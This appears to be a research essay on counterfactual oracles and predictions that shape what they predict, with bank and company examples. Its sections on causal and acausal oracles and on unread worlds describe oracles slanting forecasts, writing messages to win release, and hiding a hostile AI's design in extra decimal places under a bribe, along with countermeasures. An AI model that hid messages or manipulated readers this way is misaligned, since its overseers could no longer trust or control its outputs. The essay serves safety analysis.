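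Using a single coin to hide both copies' answers at once would remove the problem in this example. Traders would see neither forecast on the days that count, and both cells in the bottom row would be 0.108. This works only if the oracle is sure that every copy and every similar system shares the same coin. If it suspects that other copies or similar systems exist beyond the operators' control, it may still treat its answer as evidence about what those systems will publish.

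### Causal and acausal oracles

Rubi and Johannes describe the two columns as different decision theories. A causal oracle considers what its prediction brings about but ignores the logical connection between its answer and those of its copies. An acausal oracle considers every dependence between the world and its prediction, including what the prediction reveals about copies, later versions of itself and similar models. They call an oracle that considers neither kind of influence "consequence-blind", and they think this would be the safest design.

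An oracle can predict a hypothetical world without being consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to someone asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer to impress their friends. An oracle could likewise forecast a world in which its forecast goes unread, while choosing its words for their effect on real readers. It could also ignore the real world and try to influence the hypothetical one, as the bank's oracle does when it treats its answer as evidence about the newspaper's.

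Acausal reasoning can also undo myopia, which here means caring only about the score for the present question. Suppose the bank asks every morning about the market a month ahead. Slanting a forecast would lower its expected score by 0.02 if the coin hid it. If people read it, the slant would make the market more predictable and raise the expected score of the next morning's forecast by 0.05. A myopic oracle that reasons causally has no reason to slant its answer, but one that reasons acausally infers that yesterday's run of the same program probably slanted its answer if and only if today's does, so it expects slanting to leave it about 0.03 better off today. Rubi and Johannes think such cooperation between runs is especially likely when the oracle expects further questions before the first one resolves.

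The same reasoning can extend to the past. Suppose an oracle considers writing a message that would persuade people to release it. Operators will shut it down before anyone reads the message, so writing it cannot cause the oracle's release within the episode. But if earlier oracles reasoned in the same way, its decision to write is evidence that they wrote such messages too, and one of them may already be free and able to reward it. An acausal oracle could therefore prefer to write the message even if it cared only about the next few minutes.

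Rubi and Johannes expect acausal oracles to be better at subtle, long-term manipulation, and causal oracles to be more likely to make overt self-fulfilling predictions at critical moments. They hope that ordinary training will produce a causal oracle, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the oracle predicts. But they admit that a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers on those examples. Their argument about what such systems could do is conceptual, and they report no experiments. The newspaper example shows that the column matters even for an oracle with no long-term aims, as long as it has a copy and tries to maximise its score.

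### Messages from worlds where nobody reads

People discussing counterfactual oracles on online forums have raised a stranger worry about who controls the unread world. Suppose the bank asks for the report its economists will have written a month from now if nobody reads the oracle's answer, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will take control during that month. The AI could then write the report itself and fill it with instructions or arguments meant for readers in worlds where the answer does get through. An oracle that honestly samples one possible report would have a 1% chance of passing on such a text, even if it had no goals of its own and no wish to deceive the bank.

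In another version of the worry, an AI that controlled the unread world could bribe the oracle. Even if the question were only about the market, the AI could make the oracle's forecast come true or simply give the oracle the maximum reward. In return it would require an answer that hides a message, such as a design that would lead readers to build the same AI sooner. The oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning to accept, because it predicts that an answer with the right hidden message will earn a better score after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's equation then fails, because the unread answer still affects the outcome if a later AI recovers it from storage.

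The AI gives something up by paying the bribe, and it gains nothing in its own world from a message that people read in a different one. It would need a reason to pay like the one in counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if you lose. If you had won, the predictor would have given you a large prize, but only if it expected you to pay after losing. Some decision theories recommend paying, and an AI that followed one of them might make sacrifices in the unread world to benefit worlds where people read the answer. An AI that cared only about the future of its own world would have no reason to do this.

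The oracle can keep its side of the bargain with almost no loss of expected score. If the bank accepts forecasts with any number of decimal places, the oracle can hide a message after the fourth place. This changes its answer by less than 0.0001 and lowers its expected score by less than 0.00000001. If the hostile AI would then prevent a fall, the oracle's score after a takeover would rise from an expected 0.904 to about 0.988. The bargain therefore raises the oracle's expected score if the chance of a takeover is more than about 1 in 8 million.

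Rounding makes signaling much less attractive. If the bank accepts only two decimal places, the best answer is 0.11. Choosing 0.12 to send a signal lowers the expected score by 0.00014, so the chance of a takeover would have to be nearly 1 in 600 for the same gain to offset the loss. A two-decimal forecast also carries less than seven bits of information, too little for a persuasive argument or a computer program.

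Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies on the same kind of limit. It chooses from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using several oracles to get round the limit. If five bits are safe but a question has 1,024 possible answers, an operator might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, and the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. Operators score the low-bandwidth oracle on answers that people read, but they could impose the same limit on a counterfactual oracle.

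Overlapping forecasts could spread the problem further back in time. If one message leads people to build the hostile AI a month early, the new date may fall within the period covered by an older forecast, and the AI could make the same offer to the oracle that produced that forecast. Such a chain can start only if a hostile AI would have appeared anyway, and it can make that AI appear earlier.

Two oracles with separate coins could each add to their answers a design for an AI that would reward the other. If each coin hides 1% of answers, people will read the second oracle's answer on 99% of the occasions when the first oracle's is hidden. Oracles that reason acausally might expect to cooperate in this way. A causal oracle wouldn't join in merely to benefit the other, but it could still accept a conditional offer, in which the AI built from the second oracle's design would reward the first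 oracle only if the first oracle's stored answer also contained a design.

Several precautions limit these chains and bargains:

- Operators can keep the forecast period short, so that an AI has little time to take control and affect the score.
- After an erasure, they can stop using oracles until the forecast period ends. Clients would lose access for a while, but since erasures are rare, insurance could compensate them. This stops chains of messages, though not a message from an AI that arises without help from an oracle.
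- Designers can have the oracle assume that every copy or simulation of itself gives a fixed default answer, and then choose its own answer as an intervention. In the newspaper example, a default of 0.1 gives a forecast of 0.108 and rules out a deal between copies. But a default of 0.9 would lead the oracle to predict selling and answer 0.950, so the designers would be choosing between the two self-fulfilling forecasts themselves.

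Conditioning on the forecast going unread gives more weight to worlds in which a hostile AI blocks it. Suppose that on one morning in 100,000 a hostile AI already controls the bank's network, and that it always stops the staff from reading the forecast. With the other numbers from the original example, conditioning raises the probability of such a morning to about 1 in 300. An AI that wanted to send messages could increase the weight of its own world by blocking forecasts. Intervening leaves the probability at 1 in 100,000. So does scoring only the forecasts that a coin hides, provided the AI cannot influence the coin.

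Intervening doesn't remove the hostile world from the forecast, though. If an AI would take control later in the month, hiding the answer that morning doesn't prevent it. The risk could even be higher in the unread world if people rely on oracles for safety research, since losing an answer might delay that work. Both forecasts include that extra risk because it is an effect of the missing answer.

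## Getting a trained model to use the intended reading

A scoring rule defines the forecast that an ideal oracle would give. A trained model only approximates such a forecast, and which one it approximates depends on the examples its developers choose and how they word its questions. They could train it only on forecasts hidden by a coin flip, or on old forecasts that nobody opened. They could also take an ordinary text predictor and tell it that nobody read the forecast. With the central bank's numbers, training on the forecasts hidden by a coin flip gives a forecast of 0.108, while training on the unopened ones gives 0.635. The text predictor, by default, also treats the unread forecast as evidence of a crisis.

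### Erased episodes, archives and prompts

Rubi and Johannes describe training on erased episodes as a form of online learning. Developers keep updating the model while people use it, but only on the answers that the coin hid. The model can't tell from the question whether the coin will hide its answer, so it learns to forecast as though the answer will be hidden, however unlikely that is. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates the scheme with Paul Christiano's "counterfactual oversight", in which the model learns to imitate a human overseer instead of forecasting events.

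Because the coin makes the two readings agree, the developers don't have to teach the model the difference between them. But examples are scarce. At an erasure rate of 0.001, a thousand questions yield one example on average. Estimating the bank's 0.108 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 960 erased days, and therefore about 960,000 questions. That would take some 2,600 years for a bank that asks one question a day, and more than two and a half years for a service that answers a thousand comparable questions a day. The developers can't use the other 999 outcomes in each thousand for this estimate, because the bank could read the forecast on those days, and the market fell on only about 5.5% of them.

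Erasure also teaches the wrong target if the hidden information reaches readers some other way. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle's answers to different questions can be logically connected. For example, a forecast for bank shares might let someone work out the missing forecast for the whole market. If the staff could do this on half of the erased mornings, the model would learn to report about 0.08.

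An archive of unopened forecasts costs almost nothing by comparison, but unless it records which days were crises, a model trained on it learns the conditional forecast. Records from before the bank had an oracle avoid that bias, but they come from a time when nobody expected a forecast. On an erased day, people do expect one and would probably have acted on it if the coin had landed the other way.

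In the classic account of prompting, given by Hubinger and colleagues in 2023, the model treats a prompt as text found somewhere in the world and infers what would have produced it. A prompt can therefore give the model the premise that nobody read the forecast only as a sentence, which could be false.

This can make a large difference. Suppose the bank's archive marks every unread forecast as unread, but also, through clerical error, marks one in a thousand of the forecasts that staff did read. Staff read so many forecasts that these errors make up a quarter of all the marks, and nearly all the errors fall on calm days. The probability of a sharp fall given the mark is then 0.49, so the prompt produces neither the conditional forecast nor the interventional one.

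Asking what would have happened *had* nobody read the forecast may work better. People who write such sentences usually hold the rest of the day fixed, and a model that imitates them might do the same. But frontier models did poorly on the story edits that Raghavan and colleagues gave them, so it would be unwise to count on this. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their account fits models further trained on human feedback, as most chat assistants now are. Developers have to measure whether a given assistant conditions or intervenes when told that nobody read the forecast.

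### Models that take their own output as evidence

A text predictor can also treat its own words as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens in sequence models, which predict each item from the ones before it. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not of what the expert knew.

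As a predictor of the expert, the model does well. When it observes the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But suppose the model now chooses a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Writing A for the choice of box,

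P(prize | A) = 1, but P(prize | do(A)) = 1/2.

The location of the prize plays the same role as a crisis at the bank. It caused the expert's choice, so that choice was evidence of the location, but it did not influence the model's random pick. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. To avoid it, a model has to treat its own outputs as interventions and outside inputs as observations. It can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having taken them.

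An oracle could make the same mistake. Its training data might be reports by analysts who could see whether a crisis was under way, and who forecast 0.9 if it was and 0.1 if it wasn't. The oracle can't see whether there is a crisis, so it imitates the analysts by writing 0.9 about as often as they did, on roughly one morning in a hundred. If it then writes a commentary and treats the 0.9 as an analyst's figure, it will describe a crisis with complete confidence, so the forecast will have distorted the rest of the report before anyone reads it.

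Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best one 60% of the time. A model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine was best. In three runs, the model conditioned on its own earlier choices, and in two of these it settled on a wrong machine. In three other runs, it treated those choices as interventions, explored for longer, and was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six short runs are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a model can become falsely confident by treating its own repeated choices as evidence. The effect should be small wherever the observations already reveal most of the hidden facts. For example, if the oracle could see that today was calm, it would not infer otherwise from having written 0.9.

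The proposed training method is called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do next, then draws its own action and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model had given to the expert's action, not on the action the model took. A model trained this way learns to treat its own past actions as interventions, provided it is flexible enough and training converges.

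This requires an expert to be available throughout training, and old records can't replace one. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. A record in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in a different place that day. The bank's archive has the same problem if it leaves out the crises. Ortega and colleagues stress that even records of every possible sequence would not solve this. In 2021 they considered learning from such records an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

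They also recommend treating an event x and the intervention do(x) as entirely different symbols. Three yes-or-no events have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each event can be either observed or set from outside. A model has to learn to forecast from each of the 64, so writing "do" in a prompt achieves little unless the model was trained on the notation.

### The Scientist AI's rule for interventions

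Bengio and colleagues draw on this analysis in their design for a predictor called the Scientist AI. Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops it. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview for non-specialists, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency rests on affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They propose limiting the first two while pursuing the third. The technical paper describes how such a predictor should treat its own answers.

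It distinguishes the predictor Q from the answer that the whole system releases, written Q̃. Under Requirement 3.28, developers must train the predictor to answer queries of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)).

This is the probability of y, in context x, if an intervention set the system's released answer about a, given b, to q. The requirement also means that when training simulates the effects of a released answer, no learning signal may pass back through that answer into the predictor, so the simulated effects can't teach it to prefer one number to another.

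One proposed way to teach the notation is to add statements in do-syntax to the training data, perhaps generated from small pieces of causal graphs. Developers could also set up toy situations in which a prediction affects what it predicts, and add the results to the data. The predictor has to learn that an intervention on a released answer can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. If the bank's oracle supposes that something made it release 0.9, it can raise the probability that traders sell this afternoon, but not the probability that a large lender failed last week. If it instead learned from a news report that it had released 0.9, it could reasonably change both probabilities, since it might have had grounds for the figure.

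The design also separates claims from facts. Its training data would record most text in the form "this source claimed X", and reserve the bare statement X for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. One could then put the unread premise to the predictor in different ways and get different correct answers:

| Premise | Probability of a sharp fall |
|---|---|
| The archive marks the forecast as unread | 0.49 |
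| Nobody read the forecast | 0.635 |
| Something kept everyone from reading the forecast, and nothing else about the day changed | 0.108 |

Requirement 3.28 doesn't quite supply the last of these, because it covers interventions on what the system releases, not on whether anyone reads it. Operators would need to teach a similar do-statement about reading, or ask instead what would happen if the system released nothing.

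Releasing nothing already serves as the baseline in the system's check for harm. For a harm H that the designers specify and a context c, the system withholds its answer if the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold α. That increase is

[logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = noprediction))]₊,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

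Both terms need the do-operator, as the bank's example shows. Suppose the harm is a sharp fall in the market, and releasing an alarming forecast would make its probability 0.3. If staff treat a withheld forecast like one they overlooked, the probability without a release is 0.108. Releasing the forecast therefore raises the log-odds by about 1.26, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. If the system instead took its baseline from past days on which nobody read a forecast, the baseline probability would be 0.635. The system would conclude that the alarming forecast made a fall less likely, and release it. A working safeguard would make this mistake more likely over time, because the more reliably it withholds answers in dangerous circumstances, the more strongly withheld answers are associated with danger.

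At the bank, silence is usually the riskier choice, because an ordinary forecast that the staff read cuts the probability of a fall from 0.108 to 0.0545. The baseline still treats silence as cautious, and the formula rounds the forecast's benefit down to zero, so losing that benefit never counts against withholding the forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. They also limit the total increase in harm over a series of answers, since many releases could each pass the threshold and still add up to a large risk.

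LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the work as a mathematical framework, and the paper states requirements for the predictor without giving a complete algorithm. The step that sorts claims from facts exists only as a specification. The paper leaves two things to later work: adding the do-statements to its formal language and testing the approach empirically. The plan isn't to start from an existing language model, though the paper suggests that fine-tuning one on this kind of data could provide some evidence for the approach. The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training behaves, but it doesn't show that a trained network would follow the rule about past and future.

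### Asking about yesterday

Developers could test directly whether a model follows the rule by asking it about something that happened the day before a forecast, then asking again with the added premise that nobody read the forecast. A model that treats the premise as an intervention should give the same answer both times. This test is derived from the rule, but Bengio and colleagues don't set it out themselves.

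In the bank example, suppose a large lender fails the day before half of all crises, but the day before only 1% of calm days. The model has no information about whether a large lender failed yesterday.

| Question | Model that conditions | Model that intervenes | Model that ignores the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a lender fail yesterday? | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| The same, if nobody reads today's forecast | 0.338 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
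| Will the market fall sharply today? | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| The same, if nobody reads today's forecast | 0.635 | 0.108 | 0.055 |

The second row identifies a model that conditions, because its estimate for the lender rises more than twentyfold. But a model that ignores the premise would still pass that part, so the test also needs the questions about today's market. Hiding the forecast does affect that market, so a model that applies the premise correctly should change its answer.

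A model could also pass because it has never learned that crises keep the bank's staff busy. To rule this out, the developers can tell it that an auditor found the forecast unopened and ask how likely it is that there was a crisis the day before. The model should condition on the auditor's finding and raise its estimate from 0.015 to 0.338. If the estimate stays at 0.015, the model has not learned the connection between unread forecasts and crises, and passing the main test doesn't show that it uses the intended reading.

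The choice of "yesterday" also needs care, because Bengio and colleagues define the past as the training data together with anything that could have helped to cause them. An event after the data ended therefore counts as future, even if it came before the forecast. A tester checking whether a model follows their rule should pick a forecast date well inside the period the data cover.

A model must pass this test to be using the interventional reading, but passing doesn't prove that it is. It might learn never to revise its beliefs about earlier dates, yet still infer from the forecast going unread that a crisis broke out this morning. The tester should also ask about that, and about anything else that affects whether the forecast is read but doesn't depend on whether it is read.

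### Outcomes that never happen

The test compares a model's answers only with one another, so a model with a poor grasp of markets could pass it. Checking accuracy requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had read the forecast, and, as with the twin network, that outcome is missing for every day when people did read it. Rubi and Johannes warn that, with no external way to verify such forecasts, training may push an oracle towards hypothetical worlds that are easy to predict rather than accurate ones.

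They don't spell out how, but it could happen if developers scored each forecast against the model's own simulation of the unread day. The simulation has to include a reason nobody read the forecast. On an ordinary day, the best forecast is 0.108, with an expected squared error of about 0.096. If a power cut has closed the exchange, prices can't fall, and a forecast of zero is always right. Training that adjusts the forecast and the simulation together can therefore reduce the error by simulating more power cuts, and no real outcome will contradict the simulation.

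The obvious remedy is to stop forecasting errors from changing the simulation. Bengio and colleagues describe a training objective with one part that fits the model's explanations to the fixed data and another that trains its forecasts while holding those explanations constant. A forecast that is hard to get right then can't alter the model's account of how markets work. They also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past one, so power cuts would be as common in the simulated days as the records imply. They haven't yet worked out whether the two-part objective meets their own formal condition for neutral training. How accurately the model learns a shared mechanism also depends on the data, which are scarce for calm days when the forecast goes unread.

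Random erasure doesn't have this problem, since erased days show what the market does when nobody has read the forecast. It also takes much less data to test a model this way than to train it. At an erasure rate of 0.001, collecting 20 erased days for a test takes around 20,000 questions, compared with 960,000 for training. The market should fall on about two of those 20 days, while a model that conditions would predict about 13 falls. A sample this small couldn't distinguish a forecast of 0.108 from one of 0.15, but it would usually show that a model had learned the wrong reading. Developers could then train on data that is easier to collect and keep the erased episodes for testing.

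## What an unread-world forecast is worth to someone who reads it

A model can pass all of these tests and still forecast a market that the bank official will never see, because she is reading its answer. We can use Armstrong and O'Rourke's small experiment to calculate how much the read and unread worlds can differ.

### Twenty-six invented companies

They invented 26 companies, numbered 1 to 26, and had an oracle predict the profit of one company at a time. If the prediction is erased, company i earns 26 − i, so unread profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and consumers see the prediction, the company earns 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. Writing c for the unread profit and o for the oracle's answer,

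profit when read = 0.7c + 0.6o.

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input is which company the question is about, and it learns only from erased episodes.

The network learns to answer o = c, which brings its squared error on erased predictions to zero. Company 20 earns 6 if its prediction goes unread. Publishing the prediction of 6 raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low by 1.8. A prediction that stays correct after publication must satisfy o = 0.7c + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75c, or 10.5 for this company.

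The error on published predictions levels off above zero, at a level we can estimate from the rule for profits. A fully trained network predicts c and the company earns 1.3c, so the squared error is (0.3c)² = 0.09c². The average of c² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so if every company comes up equally often, the expected squared error is 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1. More training on erased episodes can't reduce this, because the network already predicts those episodes exactly. If developers kept retraining the network on published results, its prediction for company 20 would rise to 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and so on towards 10.5.

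Whether the error matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding how much to pay for company 20 would undervalue it at 6. Someone who only wants to know which company will earn the most gets the right answer if the oracle publishes a forecast for every company, because publication then multiplies every profit by 1.3. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. This property is easily lost, for example if the oracle publishes a forecast for only one company and that company would have earned between 20 and 24 unread. Publication would then lift its profit above the leader's 25.

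The conditional and interventional forecasts both equal c here, because erasure is unrelated to how well a company does. Even if erasures were more common for some companies than others, the network would still learn the right profit for each, because its input identifies the company and nothing else affects the unread profit.

A test to distinguish the readings would need a cause that affects both profit and erasure but isn't among the network's inputs. Suppose that one year in ten is a recession, which halves company 20's unread profit from 6 to 3, and that predictions are erased 9% of the time in recessions and 1% of the time otherwise. Half of all erasures then happen in recessions, so a network trained on the erased cases would predict 4.5, while the average unread profit over all years is 5.7.

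### Choosing a number for a decision

The central bank example has such a hidden cause, and there are three forecasts of a sharp fall in its market. The conditional forecast is 0.635 and the interventional forecast is 0.108. The third, the risk once the staff have read the forecast and steadied the market, is about 0.054. In 100,000 days, the staff read the forecast on 800 crisis days and 98,901 calm days. The market falls sharply on about 400 of those crisis days and 4,945 of those calm days, which is 5,345 of 99,701 days in total.

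Planning after publication should use that last number. A bank treasurer who knows that her colleagues have read the forecast and acted on it should plan for a 5.4% chance of a fall when she decides how much cash to keep ready for the afternoon. If she used 10.8%, she would prepare for twice the actual risk.

To measure the effect of publishing, the bank must compare the same mixture of days with and without a reader. If the staff read every forecast, the risk would be 0.0545, slightly above 0.054 because the read days would then include every crisis. Reading therefore lowers the risk by 0.108 − 0.0545, or about 5 percentage points. An official who compared the bank's records of unread and read days would get 0.635 − 0.054, or 58 points, and overstate the value of the oracle almost elevenfold.

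Warnings are the hardest case, because a warning is supposed to prevent what it predicts. To compare the forecasts as warnings, suppose that the oracle's input includes whether a large lender failed yesterday. Such a failure comes the day before half of all crises and 1% of calm days. Suppose also that the bank's measures are expensive, so it now takes them only if the forecast is above 0.3.

| | Given that the forecast went unread | If nobody reads it | If the bank takes its measures |
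|---|---|---|---|
| A lender failed yesterday | 0.892 | 0.368 | 0.201 |
| No lender failed | 0.504 | 0.104 | 0.052 |

With the conditional forecast, the bank would take its measures every morning and prevent one fall for about every 19 mornings. With the interventional forecast, it would act only after a lender had failed, on about five mornings a year, and prevent one fall for every six mornings it acted. If it used the right-hand column, it would never take the measures. That column's figures assume that the bank takes them, so on a morning after a lender's failure the bank would read 0.201, do nothing and face a risk of 0.368.

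Doctors can make the same mistake. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because those in its training data had gone straight into intensive care and done well as a result. If a hospital had treated asthma patients as outpatients because of this prediction, it would have withdrawn the care that made the predicted risk low.

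Medical statisticians have had to ask which risk a prediction refers to. *Prediction meets causal inference* lists several candidates, including the risk with no treatment and the risk under current standard treatment, and finds that it is unclear which one many published models are meant to estimate. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* says that deciding whether to start treatment requires the risk without treatment. British guidelines, for instance, recommend considering statins for people whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. A common way to estimate untreated risk is to exclude everyone already on treatment from the data. This resembles training an oracle on forecasts that happened to go unread, because the people left in the data may differ from those who were treated.

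Using the wrong risk introduces bias as well as noise. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, argues that each research question matches only one analysis strategy, and that any other will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Besides the right baseline, the bank needs to know how much its measures would help, which can vary separately from the risk. Here they lower the risk by 0.167 after a lender's failure and by 0.052 on other mornings, so acting helps most on the mornings when the risk is highest. Officials can't assume this will always be true. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over job training for the unemployed, in which one side wants to keep places for people at moderate risk of staying out of work, arguing that training is wasted on those at high risk. Forecasts of what would happen to each person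 with and without training could settle this, but a forecast of who will stay unemployed can't. Swiss data suggest that training tends to help people at higher risk more.

The bank's oracle could likewise report a pair of forecasts, one for each course of action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes, crediting Hudson, that predictions conditional on the reader's response are free of the forecast's influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. But confounding can return if the bank tends to act on days that are unusual for reasons the oracle can't see. Operators could avoid this by tossing a second coin on erased days, when the bank sees no forecast, to decide whether it takes its measures. Those days would provide training data for both forecasts, but the bank would take or omit some measures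 blindly.

### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig thinks a counterfactual question is the wrong one to ask an oracle. People who consult an oracle already know they will read its answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". He doesn't regard a forecast's influence as a fault to remove, because people ask for forecasts in order to be influenced by them.

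This is correct for the treasurer. She wants to know what will happen that afternoon, and a forecast that assumes nobody reads it would mislead her. The same is true for someone buying shares in company 20.

It is much less convincing for warnings. A warning has to describe what will happen if nobody heeds it, but it is meant to be heeded. If a sign says the bridge ahead will collapse under a lorry, it is useful to a lorry driver who reads it and turns round, even though the bridge doesn't then collapse. Holtman writes that if we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to become "self-negating prophecies". Zezulka and Genin add that we usually want predictions of low risk to come true.

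Accuracy after publication is therefore a poor test of a warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that if a medical model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because using it has changed nothing. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome.) Some models harm a group of patients when doctors act on them, yet remain good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, because the harmed patients do as badly as predicted.

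By the same reasoning, the bank should expect a forecast of 0.108 to be too high on mornings when people read it and act. But a forecast can also be too high because the oracle is inaccurate. The bank can distinguish a successful warning from a bad forecast only by checking the oracle's accuracy on the erased mornings.

I think the objection is a good reason not to publish an unread-world forecast without saying what it is, but not a reason to avoid using one as a baseline. However, assuming that no one reads the forecast excludes more than a warning needs to. The official wants to know the risk if the bank takes no measures, and an unread-world forecast gives her that only if reading affects the market solely through those measures. If traders also read the forecast and panic, the unread-world forecast leaves out the panic, which she also needs to know about.

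### Forecasts that stay true when read

Two proposals from 2026 aim at forecasts that survive publication. Bengio and colleagues state a condition that they call the performative prediction consistency constraint. If Q is the predictor and Q̃ the answer that the system releases, a number q released in reply to a question about y in context x should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

The predictor should still give q after accounting for the effects of releasing q, which counts as an intervention under their Requirement 3.28. This constraint gives 10.5 for company 20 and 0.0545 for the original bank, whose staff act on every forecast they read.

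Such a forecast omits the baseline. An official who sees only 0.0545 can't tell that the risk would double if she and her colleagues relaxed. The predictor can still estimate that risk, and the system's harm check already compares releasing a forecast with withholding it, but someone has to ask for that comparison and show it to her.

The constraint can also have more than one solution. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, the software around the predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. It might choose the number with the lowest predicted probability of harm. That would select 0.1 and probably prevent a run, but the system would then be choosing an outcome as well as forecasting one, although it would do so openly and by a rule that people wrote.

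Sometimes no number satisfies the constraint. One example is the bank that acts only on forecasts above 0.3, on a morning after a lender has failed. If the forecast is above 0.3, the bank acts and the risk is 0.201. Otherwise it does nothing and the risk is 0.368. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release a number that comes as close as possible to satisfying the constraint. Here that number is 0.3, which differs from the resulting risk by 0.068, while every number above 0.3 differs by more than 0.099. The fallback therefore releases the highest forecast that doesn't prompt the bank to act, on the mornings when the risk is greatest. The harm check wouldn't block this forecast, because withholding it would also leave the risk at 0.368. A rule that put harm first would release a higher number and get the bank to act, but that number would be further from the resulting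 risk.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He worries less about an answer's influence than about the oracle's freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true if reported, which a capable system might learn to exploit. The set must meet two conditions. First, if a reader settles on any narrower part of the set and acts on it, the resulting probability must lie in the set. Second, every probability in the set must result from some such reading. The oracle has to report the smallest set that meets both conditions, so it has no choice of answer. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that this smallest set exists.

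One finds the set by starting with the outcome when the oracle gives no answer. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is then 0.4. Announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31, and announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23. The sequence falls towards 0.1, a forecast that comes true when announced. If the answer has to be an interval, and announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual values would produce, the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. In general, when a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and small changes in the forecast never make it jump, the interval runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated asking would reach. For company 20 it would run from 6 to 10.5.

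This gives up precision. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 would also come true for the startup, but the interval leaves them out because a process that starts from 0.4 never reaches them. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but in his worked example it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which is little help to a founder deciding whether to give up her job. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set in that example is a continuous range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points above it. The method also requires the oracle to predict how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since outcomes can be observed only for the answer it does give. Random erasure could supply one of the missing reactions, the reaction to silence.

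The set exists even in the case where no single number works. For the bank with the 0.3 threshold, on a morning after a lender's failure, the interval runs from 0.201 to 0.368. It contains the threshold, so the official still has to decide whether to act. It would help her more if the oracle labelled the two ends, since one is the risk if the bank takes its measures and the other is the risk if it doesn't.
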